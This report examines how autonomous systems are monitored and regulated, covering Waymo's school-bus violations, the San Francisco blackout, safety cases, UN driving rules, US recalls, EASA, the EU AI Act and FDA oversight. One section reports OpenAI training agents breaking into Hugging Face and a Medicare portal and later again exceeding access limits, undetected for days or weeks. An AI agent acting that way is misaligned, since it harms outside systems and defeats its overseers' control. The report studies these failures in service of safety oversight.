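At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The bus was picking up students on the other side of the undivided road, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The weather was clear. The NTSB reconstructed the incident from video and published preliminary findings in March:

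1. The Waymo car stopped, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three other cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus.
5. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with its stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

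The software had detected a difficulty and requested help while the car was in a safe position. The person then gave a wrong label, and the car acted on it immediately. If the car had instead waited for the stop arms to fold back, it would not have broken the law.

The NTSB has not yet determined the cause or explained the answer. A poor video image would call for better equipment, and a careless answer for better training or a second opinion. The November fix stopped the software from putting too much weight on keeping out of a bus's way. It could have worked as intended and still not prevented this incident, because the car moved off for a different reason.

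Two days later, another Waymo car passed a school bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January. By then the violations had continued despite the update and the recall, district spokesperson JJ Maldonado told Education Week (2026).

Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said at a Senate hearing in February that the company was evaluating every incident and developing further fixes, some of which it had already installed, according to The Verge (2026). Waymo was also collecting data with the district on different lighting patterns.

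### The recall query of November 2026

NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November 2026 to determine whether the fix was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. It will also investigate what caused the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

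Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is confidential, but the public figures allow a rough inference. At least 20 of the 25 incidents that the two school systems had documented by late November happened before Waymo finished the update. If NHTSA included all of these, it must know of more than 20 later ones, but Austin's published total rose by only five between 20 November and mid-January. In that case, many of the later incidents must have happened after mid-January, happened outside Austin or become known in some other way.

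The later incidents show that the fix did not make the cars stop reliably for school buses. The cars may still have improved, even though most of the incidents happened after the fix, because that period is much longer and Waymo's weekly mileage roughly doubled between October 2025 and the following spring. For example, if there had been 20 incidents in the three months before the fix and 30 in nine school months after it, with twice as many miles driven each month, incidents per mile would have fallen by 75 per cent.

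Waymo responded that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If true, the lack of citations is significant evidence of improvement. Austin documented 24 violations in about five months. If only a third had led to citations, the same rate would have produced about seven more in the school months from April to early November, and the chance of receiving none would have been about 1 in 1,000.

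This calculation assumes that Waymo's cars encountered as many buses as before and that the authorities checked for violations just as carefully. A car can also pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation. Bot Mutiny could not verify Waymo's claim, and by mid-November 2026 NHTSA had not announced whether it found the fix adequate.

#### Comparing the cars with human drivers

Waymo maintains that its cars perform better around school buses than human drivers do. In January 2026 it said they safely handled thousands of school bus encounters every week, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). Koopman roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers.

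Human drivers commit this offence often. The cameras on Austin's buses record just over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and on 12 January five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were not Waymo's. To compare human drivers with Waymo's vehicles, a researcher needs to know how often each group encounters a stopped bus.

At 7,000 illegal passes a year, human drivers would have committed about 3,500 in the half school year in which Waymo's cars committed 24, so Waymo accounted for about 0.7 per cent of the violations, or roughly 1 in 150. Settling the disagreement requires knowing what share of the vehicles that encountered stopped buses in Austin were Waymo cars. If the share was more than 1 in 150, Waymo's cars did better than human drivers, and if it was less, they did worse. Koopman's estimate would be right if the share was about 1 in 1,500.

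NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on 3 December, asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. It also requested video of any involvement by remote assistants and asked how Waymo first learned of each incident, which would show how many errors the company found itself.

### The San Francisco blackout

The software can also correctly detect that it is in difficulty and request help when too few people are available to respond. On 20 December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. A Reuters photograph reproduced by Fox Business shows one stopped in the road.

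Waymo described the problem a few days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some blocked the road while they waited.

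Sharing requests among a team helps little when one event affects the whole fleet, as it did here. If 700 requests arrived in the same minute and Waymo's 70 or so assistants took 30 seconds to answer each one, the last car would wait about five minutes. Waiting cars can also block other cars, which may then need help too.

This failure was apparent quickly, because the cars sent requests and people in the street could see them standing still. Waymo suspended its service and resumed it the following day. To correct the problem, it announced an update that would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

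Sending fewer requests would shorten the backlog but also remove a human check at some junctions. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new. Its cars' record at 7,000 dark junctions is some evidence that they can manage without confirmation, although assistants had confirmed the decision at an unknown number of these. How well the update works will become clear only in another large power cut.

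### Software agents

Software agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on computers with little or no human direction. When they act outside their limits, the owners of other computers may notice before the developer does. Intruders attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had likely carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

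OpenAI took longer to learn of an earlier incident. On 18 June, an agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and the company did not find out until August, at least 44 days later.

A self-driving car that hits something stays at the scene, and witnesses can read the company's name on its side. When an agent breaks into computers, it may leave traces only in their records, and their owner may not know whose agent it was. A developer that relies on outside complaints to find such intrusions may therefore have to wait for a victim to notice something, investigate it and identify the source.

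After tracing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI moved to contain the agents and later paused some of its training. Despite these measures, an agent in another training run again got past limits on its access on 20 September, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run too.

### The cases compared

| Case | Was a person watching? | Who noticed? | How long did it take? | Did the correction work? |
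|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Yes, but often looking at a phone | The driver | Until about a second before impact | Yes, in a simulation of the same crash |
| Waymo and school buses, autumn 2025 | No | Waymo, the news media and the Austin district | Up to several weeks | Not fully, as violations continued |
| Waymo in Austin, 12 January 2026 | Only to answer a question | The district | Two days or less | Unknown, as the NTSB has not determined the cause |
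| Waymo, San Francisco blackout | Only to answer requests | The software and people in the street | Almost no time | Unknown until another large power cut |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Nobody who stopped it in time | Hugging Face | Five days or less, then four more for OpenAI | Not fully, as another agent exceeded its limits |
| OpenAI agent and Medicare | Nobody who stopped it in time | OpenAI learned of it in August | At least 44 days | Unknown |

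The Tempe crash is the only case in the table in which a person's sole task was to watch the system, and the only one in which someone died. This does not mean that human monitors make systems more dangerous, because Uber's software in 2018 was far less capable than Waymo's in 2025, and test drivers who prevent a crash rarely become the subject of a federal investigation. Finding out how many crashes such drivers prevent would require records of ordinary test drives.

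### What case reports leave out

Investigators can examine only failures that someone has noticed. Koopman points out that most of the school-bus reports come from Austin because its buses have cameras, whereas reports from Atlanta depend on someone witnessing a violation. A city may therefore have no reports because the cars there always stop or because its buses have no cameras. Waymo's own monitoring could detect some of the unreported failures, but only those that its software or staff recognise as errors.

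Collisions are much harder to overlook than near misses. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and Waymo informed NHTSA the same day. Passing a school bus without hitting anyone often leads to no report, so a collection of case reports will contain too many collisions relative to near misses.

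Even the number of known incidents depends on the source. Published totals for Austin include 19, 20, 23 and 24 violations, partly because their dates differ. NHTSA's summary of the recall query lists eight citations from the district. Bot Mutiny could not explain why this differs from the 19 violations that Reuters was still reporting in November 2026. Someone who compared the totals without checking their dates and definitions could see an improvement or a decline that never happened.

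The explanations also come from parties with an interest in the outcome. Waymo traced the incidents to a single release in its own recall report, and the Austin district was considering legal action when it published its counts. The bus videos are stronger evidence that a violation occurred than either side's account is of why it occurred. After a further recall in 2026, Koopman asked in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* how Waymo validates its quick fixes and how many it has made without a recall or news coverage.

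A case report can still settle some questions without showing how often a failure occurs. One video of a driverless car passing a school bus with its lights flashing disproves the claim that the system always stops for such buses. The January incident shows that asking a person for help can turn a safe stop into a violation. Engineers at other companies can test their own systems for the same weakness without knowing how often it occurs at Waymo.

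A full explanation may have to wait for the NTSB's final report, which Koopman expected 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened, or between January 2027 and January 2028. Waymo's software will have changed many times by then. The NTSB's recommendations could still help other companies, but Waymo and its regulators have to decide whether the present version is safe before the NTSB finishes investigating the older one.

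## What regulators require in place of a human monitor

Regulators often have to decide whether to allow a driverless vehicle on public roads when investigators have not yet explained its latest failure. When a vehicle has a human driver, regulators can rely partly on that person. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts most international work on vehicle rules. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed while a driver supervises, and treats the driver's involvement as making up for the system's limits. In the Volvo experiments, more than a quarter of supervising drivers failed to make up for such a limit.

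UN and EU rules require manufacturers of driverless vehicles to argue in writing that the vehicles are safe, and then to collect data that could prove the argument wrong. US federal law requires much less before a vehicle enters service and relies on NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, to act when problems appear.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It includes a claim about how safe the system is and under what conditions. The evidence consists of test results, calculations and records, and the argument explains why they support the claim. The argument also relies on assumptions that it does not prove.

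Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle between a railway station and a hospital. A much simplified safety case for pedestrians might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On this route, the shuttle will hit a pedestrian no more than once in ten years on average |
| Argument | Collisions per year = crossings per year × chance that the shuttle fails to stop at a crossing |
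| Evidence | No collisions in 300,000 simulated crossings |
| Assumptions | About 20 people a day cross in front of the shuttle, and simulated pedestrians are as hard to detect as real ones |

By the 3/n rule, 300,000 crossings without a collision put the chance of failing to stop at no more than 1 in 100,000, with 95 per cent confidence. Twenty crossings a day make 7,300 a year, so the company expects at most 0.073 collisions a year, or one in about 14 years, which meets the claim.

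Three months later the hospital opens an entrance on the other side of the road, and 60 people a day now cross in front of the shuttle. The upper limit rises to 0.22 collisions a year, or more than one every five years. The software and simulation results haven't changed, but the results no longer support the claim because one assumption has failed.

Writing the assumption down lets the company monitor it. The claim allows for about 27 crossings a day, so the company could promise to suspend the service and review the case if the shuttle counts more than 25 in a day. The count doesn't require labels, because even a detector that missed a few pedestrians would show that their number had tripled.

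The assumption about the simulator is harder to check. Hospital visitors include people in wheelchairs and on crutches, and if the simulator had none, the shuttle may be worse at detecting them than the tests suggest. Counting crossings cannot reveal this, because the count omits anyone the network fails to detect. The company would have to label a sample of recordings, or add a brake that works independently of the network, as in runtime assurance.

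### Who checks the argument

The company that writes a safety case usually cannot sell or operate its product unless the case succeeds, so it has a motive to collect evidence that the product is safe and to stop looking once it has enough. Its engineers may do this without being dishonest, since people who have worked on a system for years tend to believe in it.

In 2006 a British Nimrod military patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that it had failed to deal with the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The inquiry also found that those responsible had widely assumed the Nimrod was already safe because it had flown for about 30 years.

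Supporters of safety cases reply that independent auditors can look for evidence a developer left out, and that operating data can overturn a case the auditors wrongly accepted. Both safeguards have limits. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, which Haddon-Cave criticised for not doing its job properly. An auditor who reads only the developer's documents may also miss a hazard they omit.

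Operating data can take a long time to overturn a claim about rare events. If the shuttle is three times as dangerous as the company claims, it still has a 74 per cent chance of completing its first year without hitting anyone. Two collisions in that year would be strong evidence against the claim, since they would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of happening if it were true. But the safety case was meant to prevent those collisions. The company can learn sooner by tracking near misses and the safety case's assumptions, provided that it has written into the safety case in advance which results would force it to stop.

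### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

Governments adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026 at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Forum is a UN body that sets common vehicle standards.

The rules come in two versions because countries regulate vehicles differently. In the EU, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, while US manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the standards. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, explains that under UN Regulation No. 185 an authority grants approval, and other countries applying the regulation recognise that approval. Governments can write the other version, Global Technical Regulation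 No. 26, into national law under either system.

Regulation No. 185 was not in force in November 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent it to governments on 30 July, and it takes effect only if no more than one-fifth of them object within six months. The earliest it can take effect is therefore the end of January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had given an estimate of about a month.

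#### A standard without a maximum crash rate

The rules contain few fixed tests. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". The statement appears in a session report in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

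The draft's requirements for driving are general. It sets no numerical performance limits and prescribes no particular technology, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley. The analysis quotes the rule that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". If a collision is unavoidable, the system must try to make it less severe.

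UN News reports that an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human. This standard is hard to express as a crash rate because, as Waymo points out, nobody has a crash rate for attentive drivers alone. A manufacturer can apply it more easily to particular situations. In the earlier example of a child who runs out from behind a parked van, a competent driver could not have stopped in time either, but might have slowed down after seeing children nearby.

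Fixed tests would be easier to enforce, and two authorities would be less likely to reach different verdicts on the same vehicle. But a network that passes 20 set manoeuvres on a track may still fail in other situations. Manufacturers could also train a network on those 20 manoeuvres, and passing them would then be weak evidence that it drives safely elsewhere.

#### What the manufacturer must provide

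The manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, deciding what to do about them and checking that staff have done it. According to Sidley, the system must cover development, production and use, and independent people inside and outside the company must audit it periodically. Such an audit might have found that Uber rarely checked the recordings of its test drivers. It would not show how well a network recognises pedestrians, so the manufacturer must also submit a safety case for the vehicle.

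The safety case must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk within its operational design domain. The manufacturer describes this domain by geographical limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. If a shuttle's domain excludes snow, the manufacturer must show that the shuttle recognises snow and stops safely, but not that it can drive in snow.

Tests must include simulation, track driving and driving on real roads. A simulator can run the hundreds of thousands of crossings that the shuttle's safety case needs, but the results are useful only if they resemble real ones. The manufacturer therefore has to show that the simulator is credible and explain its limits. For example, the manufacturer could stage 200 crossings on a track, repeat them in the simulator and compare when the vehicle begins to brake in each. The authority can ask for demonstrations or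 further tests if it isn't convinced.

Each vehicle also needs a recorder for safety-related data. According to Sidley, the recorder must resist tampering and provide its data in a standard format through an electronic connection, and the manufacturer must supply the information needed to interpret the data.

AUTOCRYPT's summary distinguishes systems that can prompt a person in the vehicle to take over from systems that never need one. If nobody responds to the prompt, the vehicle must reach a fallback state, which the rules call a mitigated risk condition.

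#### What manufacturers must report, and what follows

Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in use, investigate events that affect safety and report them to the authorities. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* calls the reportable events "critical and significant occurrences". The regulation lists them in an annex, sorted by the type of report they require. One entry in the draft was a failure to meet the driving requirements, such as a collision.

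According to GlobalAutoRegs, China proposed in April 2026 to delete this example because an automated vehicle can be in a collision that it neither caused nor could have avoided. The point is reasonable, since in some of Waymo's crashes another vehicle hit its car from behind. But if manufacturers report only the collisions they consider failures, the authority has to trust their judgement. It could avoid this by requiring reports of every collision above a certain severity and deciding for itself which ones show a fault.

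A car can fail to meet the driving requirements without a collision, so the same entry could cover a car that illegally passes a school bus. The manufacturer can report this only if it notices the violation. Unlike Austin's school district, it would not normally have video from the buses.

The report is supposed to lead to an analysis and, where necessary, a change to the vehicle or the safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs, guidance proposed in May 2026 would require manufacturers to analyse every occurrence but not always to take corrective action. They could also close a case without making every change the analysis identified. This avoids pointless work when, for example, a cyclist hits a parked car, but it gives manufacturers considerable discretion. An authority would need to read the analyses to see whether they were using it well.

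Crashes are too rare to provide a quick warning. GlobalAutoRegs summarises work that the European Commission presented in October 2026 on safety performance indicators, including measures of near misses and risky driving. One indicator is the distance to the vehicle in front. Another is time to collision, which is that distance divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres a second has a time to collision of 2 seconds.

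The researchers tested the indicators on a dataset containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision with 0.832, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Most alarms based on either indicator would still be false because crashes are rare, but a rise in an indicator across a whole fleet could reveal a problem before anyone is hurt.

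The data came from SHRP2, a US study of ordinary drivers, so the results may not apply to automated cars. Such indicators also don't record near misses with pedestrians the vehicle fails to detect.

#### Problems left for later

In September 2026, the UK listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching instructions for how an authority should assess them, and assessment instructions that match no requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An authority could therefore know what a manufacturer must do without knowing what evidence to accept. The guidance document that GlobalAutoRegs lists for the World Forum's November session is meant to make authorities apply the rules more consistently.

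Rules for remote staff are also unsettled. The UK proposed sorting their work into four kinds: switching off a vehicle's automated driving, overseeing a fleet, giving information to a vehicle that continues to drive itself, and driving a vehicle from a distance. It also suggested considering requirements for what a vehicle must do when expected remote help does not arrive. During the San Francisco blackout, cars waiting for remote staff to answer blocked the road.

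Japan has raised the question of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing what the vehicle does. Such a system's decisions are hard to explain or reproduce, and the cause of an accident is hard to find. A safety case is also harder to write. In a conventional design, engineers can provide separate evidence that a car detects a child, predicts the child's path and brakes, but a single network may have no intermediate output to test. Waymo traced its school-bus violations to the way its software predicted other road users' actions, which would have been harder if prediction had not been a distinct function.

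Japan then asked governments and companies for their views. According to GlobalAutoRegs, most thought that Regulation No. 185 generally applied to end-to-end systems and that these systems should not be a special case. That is consistent with rules that avoid prescribing technology, but it leaves each authority to decide how much explanation it needs.

Software updates complicate approval, because an authority approves a vehicle once but its manufacturer may change the software every few weeks. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed auditing how a company manages its AI models, including their data, testing and changes, so that authorities would not have to approve every new model. Urgent fixes could then reach vehicles quickly, but so could a harmful update if the company's own tests missed the fault.

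#### Existing rules in the EU and China

The EU already had its own approval procedure for fully automated vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a safety management system, sets criteria for judging a manufacturer's tests and simulations, and specifies which data from vehicles in use the manufacturer must report to the approval authority. According to Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026), however, safety assessment of vehicles in use "remains conceptual, not yet operational". The article describes CERTAIN, an EU-funded project that is developing a system for such monitoring because periodic vehicle inspections were not designed for complex driving software.

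China published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In January 2026, China's representative told UN experts that the national rules were based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

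No US federal agency has to approve a car's driving software before the car enters service. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which by law must be specific and objective. Sidley says no such federal regulation exists yet for automated driving. A car with an ordinary steering wheel, brakes and lights can therefore meet every federal standard even if no one outside the company has checked whether its network recognises pedestrians. States can set further conditions.

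A vehicle without ordinary controls needs special permission. On 30 July 2026 NHTSA allowed Amazon-owned Zoox to charge for rides in vehicles with no steering wheel, once it has state and local approval. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that there was "no data behind the promises" (ABC News, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, 2026). His complaint resembles the main objection to safety cases, but a safety case would at least have required Zoox to connect each claim to evidence that others could dispute.

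NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, described the agency as a "cop on the beat". It can investigate a suspected defect, demand information and press for a recall. It finds defects partly through crash reports, which companies must file under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*. Companies must report the most severe crashes within five days and less severe ones monthly, according to a notice in the Federal Register. The current version excludes minor crashes with property damage below a threshold.

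According to OMB.report, a company must report a crash if the automated system was in use during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. This includes crashes where the software switched itself off just before impact. NHTSA looks for patterns in the reports that may point to a defect in a particular vehicle or system.

The order covers only crashes, so a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone does not trigger a report. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety complains that most companies do not report their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

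The American approach allows fast changes. Waymo corrected the fault behind its school-bus recall without waiting for an authority to approve the new software. Requiring prior approval might have delayed the correction, but it might also have stopped the faulty release. The American approach also relies on NHTSA's ability to make companies fix defects. The recall tested that ability, and violations continued afterward.

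NHTSA is considering voluntary guidance that would resemble the UN rules. On 31 July 2026 it asked for comments on possible chapters about safety cases, safety management systems, remote assistance and monitoring after deployment. The comment period is due to last until 31 July 2027. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand the agency's authority and replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

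The United States supported the UN rules, but that does not make them American law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process to adopt all or part of the regulation. A country that decides it cannot adopt the regulation must explain this in writing. Sidley considers it almost certain that the US will not copy the text into its regulations. Manufacturers that want to sell the same vehicle abroad may still have to write a safety case.

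### Aviation without a pilot in control

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by the human's role. At Level 1, AI assists a person. At Level 2, it can make decisions and act automatically while a person oversees it. At Level 3, it operates with little or no real-time human intervention. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that operators may trust a system's output too much or too little.

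EASA's main document on the subject is a concept paper, which is guidance and does not bind manufacturers as a regulation does. The second issue, from March 2024, covered Levels 1 and 2. EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments on it until 12 August. This issue adds Level 3, including operations in which the human is remote or absent.

Without a person to catch errors, regulators rely more on evidence about the system. EASA's framework calls for evidence that an AI system works safely within its declared operating conditions. The developer has to define requirements, test the system in normal, abnormal and rare conditions, and control which version is in use. It must also show how it selected and labelled its data and whether they represent the conditions of use, because a network's behaviour depends on the examples it learned from.

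EASA applies this in proportion to the risk and to how much anyone relies on the output. It gives the example of AI tools used by aviation companies. A tool may need no formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies everything it produces. If a company relies on the output without that check, the tool has to meet a standard that matches the risk. Suppose a program searches photographs of an aircraft's skin for cracks. An airline whose engineers inspect every panel anyway would need little evidence about the program, but an airline that inspects only the panels the program flags would have to show how many cracks the program misses.

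EASA asks how a developer will detect and manage worse performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. A change in the data does not by itself show that performance has worsened, so the developer also needs correct answers from another source to check the system's output against. For a landing system, these could come from satellite navigation or ground-based instruments that record the aircraft's true path.

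EASA also asks who is responsible for decisions made with advanced automation, and whether people can realistically perform their expected role when something goes wrong. For a remote pilot who oversees ten drones, the answer would have to account for a storm that affects all ten at once.

Binding rules may come from a separate proposal, NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that EASA published on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In September 2026 EASA still described both NPA 2025-07 and Issue 03 as proposals. EASA's research project on machine learning has studied how to assess whether a model generalises, whether its data are complete and whether it still works when its inputs are altered. EASA calls these topics central to making assurance practicable.

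### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI used for decisions about jobs, education or credit, and AI used as a safety component in certain products. The Act requires developers to make human oversight possible, while the UN driving rules set out what can replace it.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The developer must design the system so that the people assigned to this job can do the following, as far as appropriate:

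- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware that they may come to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

These abilities closely match a monitor's jobs of noticing, judging and intervening. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so the Act does not require someone to watch every output. It is less clear how much watching effective oversight requires. A person with the authority to stop any of 1,000 systems will still miss nearly every error if they look at each for only a few seconds a day.

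The warning about relying too much on a system reflects decades of experiments, but knowing a system's limits may not help much, since some of the Volvo drivers trusted the car even after learning what it couldn't do.

Under Article 72, once a system is on the market, its provider, usually the developer, must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must write a monitoring plan in advance and include it in the technical documentation. The Act requires monitoring in proportion to the risks but does not fix how many outputs a provider must label, so a plan could formally comply and still label too few to detect a doubling in rare errors. Under Article 73, providers must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them and sooner in the most serious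 cases.

These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

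These articles mostly don't apply to cars and aircraft, because the EU puts the corresponding requirements into its vehicle and aviation rules. EASA is doing this with NPA 2025-07, so it has to reconcile the Act's requirement for effective oversight with Level 3 operations in which no human is present.

### Medical AI in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews evidence for many AI-based medical devices before they go on sale, as it did for the system that screens photographs of the retina. Once a device is on sale, the FDA's binding requirements mostly concern harm that someone has noticed. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them, normally within 30 days of learning of them. If urgent action is needed to prevent a risk of substantial harm, the deadline is five working days.

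These reports do little to reveal missed diagnoses, because the manufacturer cannot report one until somebody discovers it and connects it with the device.

In its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the FDA recommended that manufacturers plan how to monitor a device's performance in use and respond to changes, but guidance does not have the force of a regulation. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect a decline caused by changes in patients or clinical practice. The FDA treated continuous monitoring as important in both documents, but created no general duty to compare a sample of a device's outputs with correct diagnoses. Without such a duty, few manufacturers had planned for monitoring, according to the review that Dolin and colleagues cite.

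The FDA has gone further in dealing with updates. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan describing the changes it intends to make to a device, how it will test them and what effects they may have. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of the retina system could plan to retrain its network for a new camera and commit to releasing the update only if it detects at least 85 per cent of diseased eyes in a set of 1,000 new images. A change outside the plan would need a separate review. Unlike an approval of the company's general procedures, the plan sets the test before the manufacturer knows the result.

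### What each regime accepts

The table sets out the main requirements as of November 2026.

| Regime | Before deployment | After deployment | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 (adopted, not yet in force) | Safety case, audited safety management, simulation, track and road tests | Monitoring, reports of occurrences, recorded data | National approval authority |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Much the same, once a country writes it into law | Much the same | Depends on national law |
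| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | Safety management, assessed tests and simulations | Reports of data from vehicles in use | National approval authority |
| US road vehicles | Manufacturer's certificate that the vehicle meets federal standards, which do not cover driving software | Crash reports, investigations, recalls | Manufacturer before, NHTSA after |
| EASA (proposals) | Evidence on data, testing, human role and operating limits | Monitoring for worse performance and changes in data | Aviation authorities |
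| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Design that allows effective human oversight, technical documentation | Monitoring plan, reports of serious incidents | Provider or an outside assessor before, national authorities after |
| FDA, AI-based medical devices | Test results and, if the manufacturer wishes, a plan for future changes | Reports of harm and dangerous malfunctions, with wider monitoring recommended | FDA |
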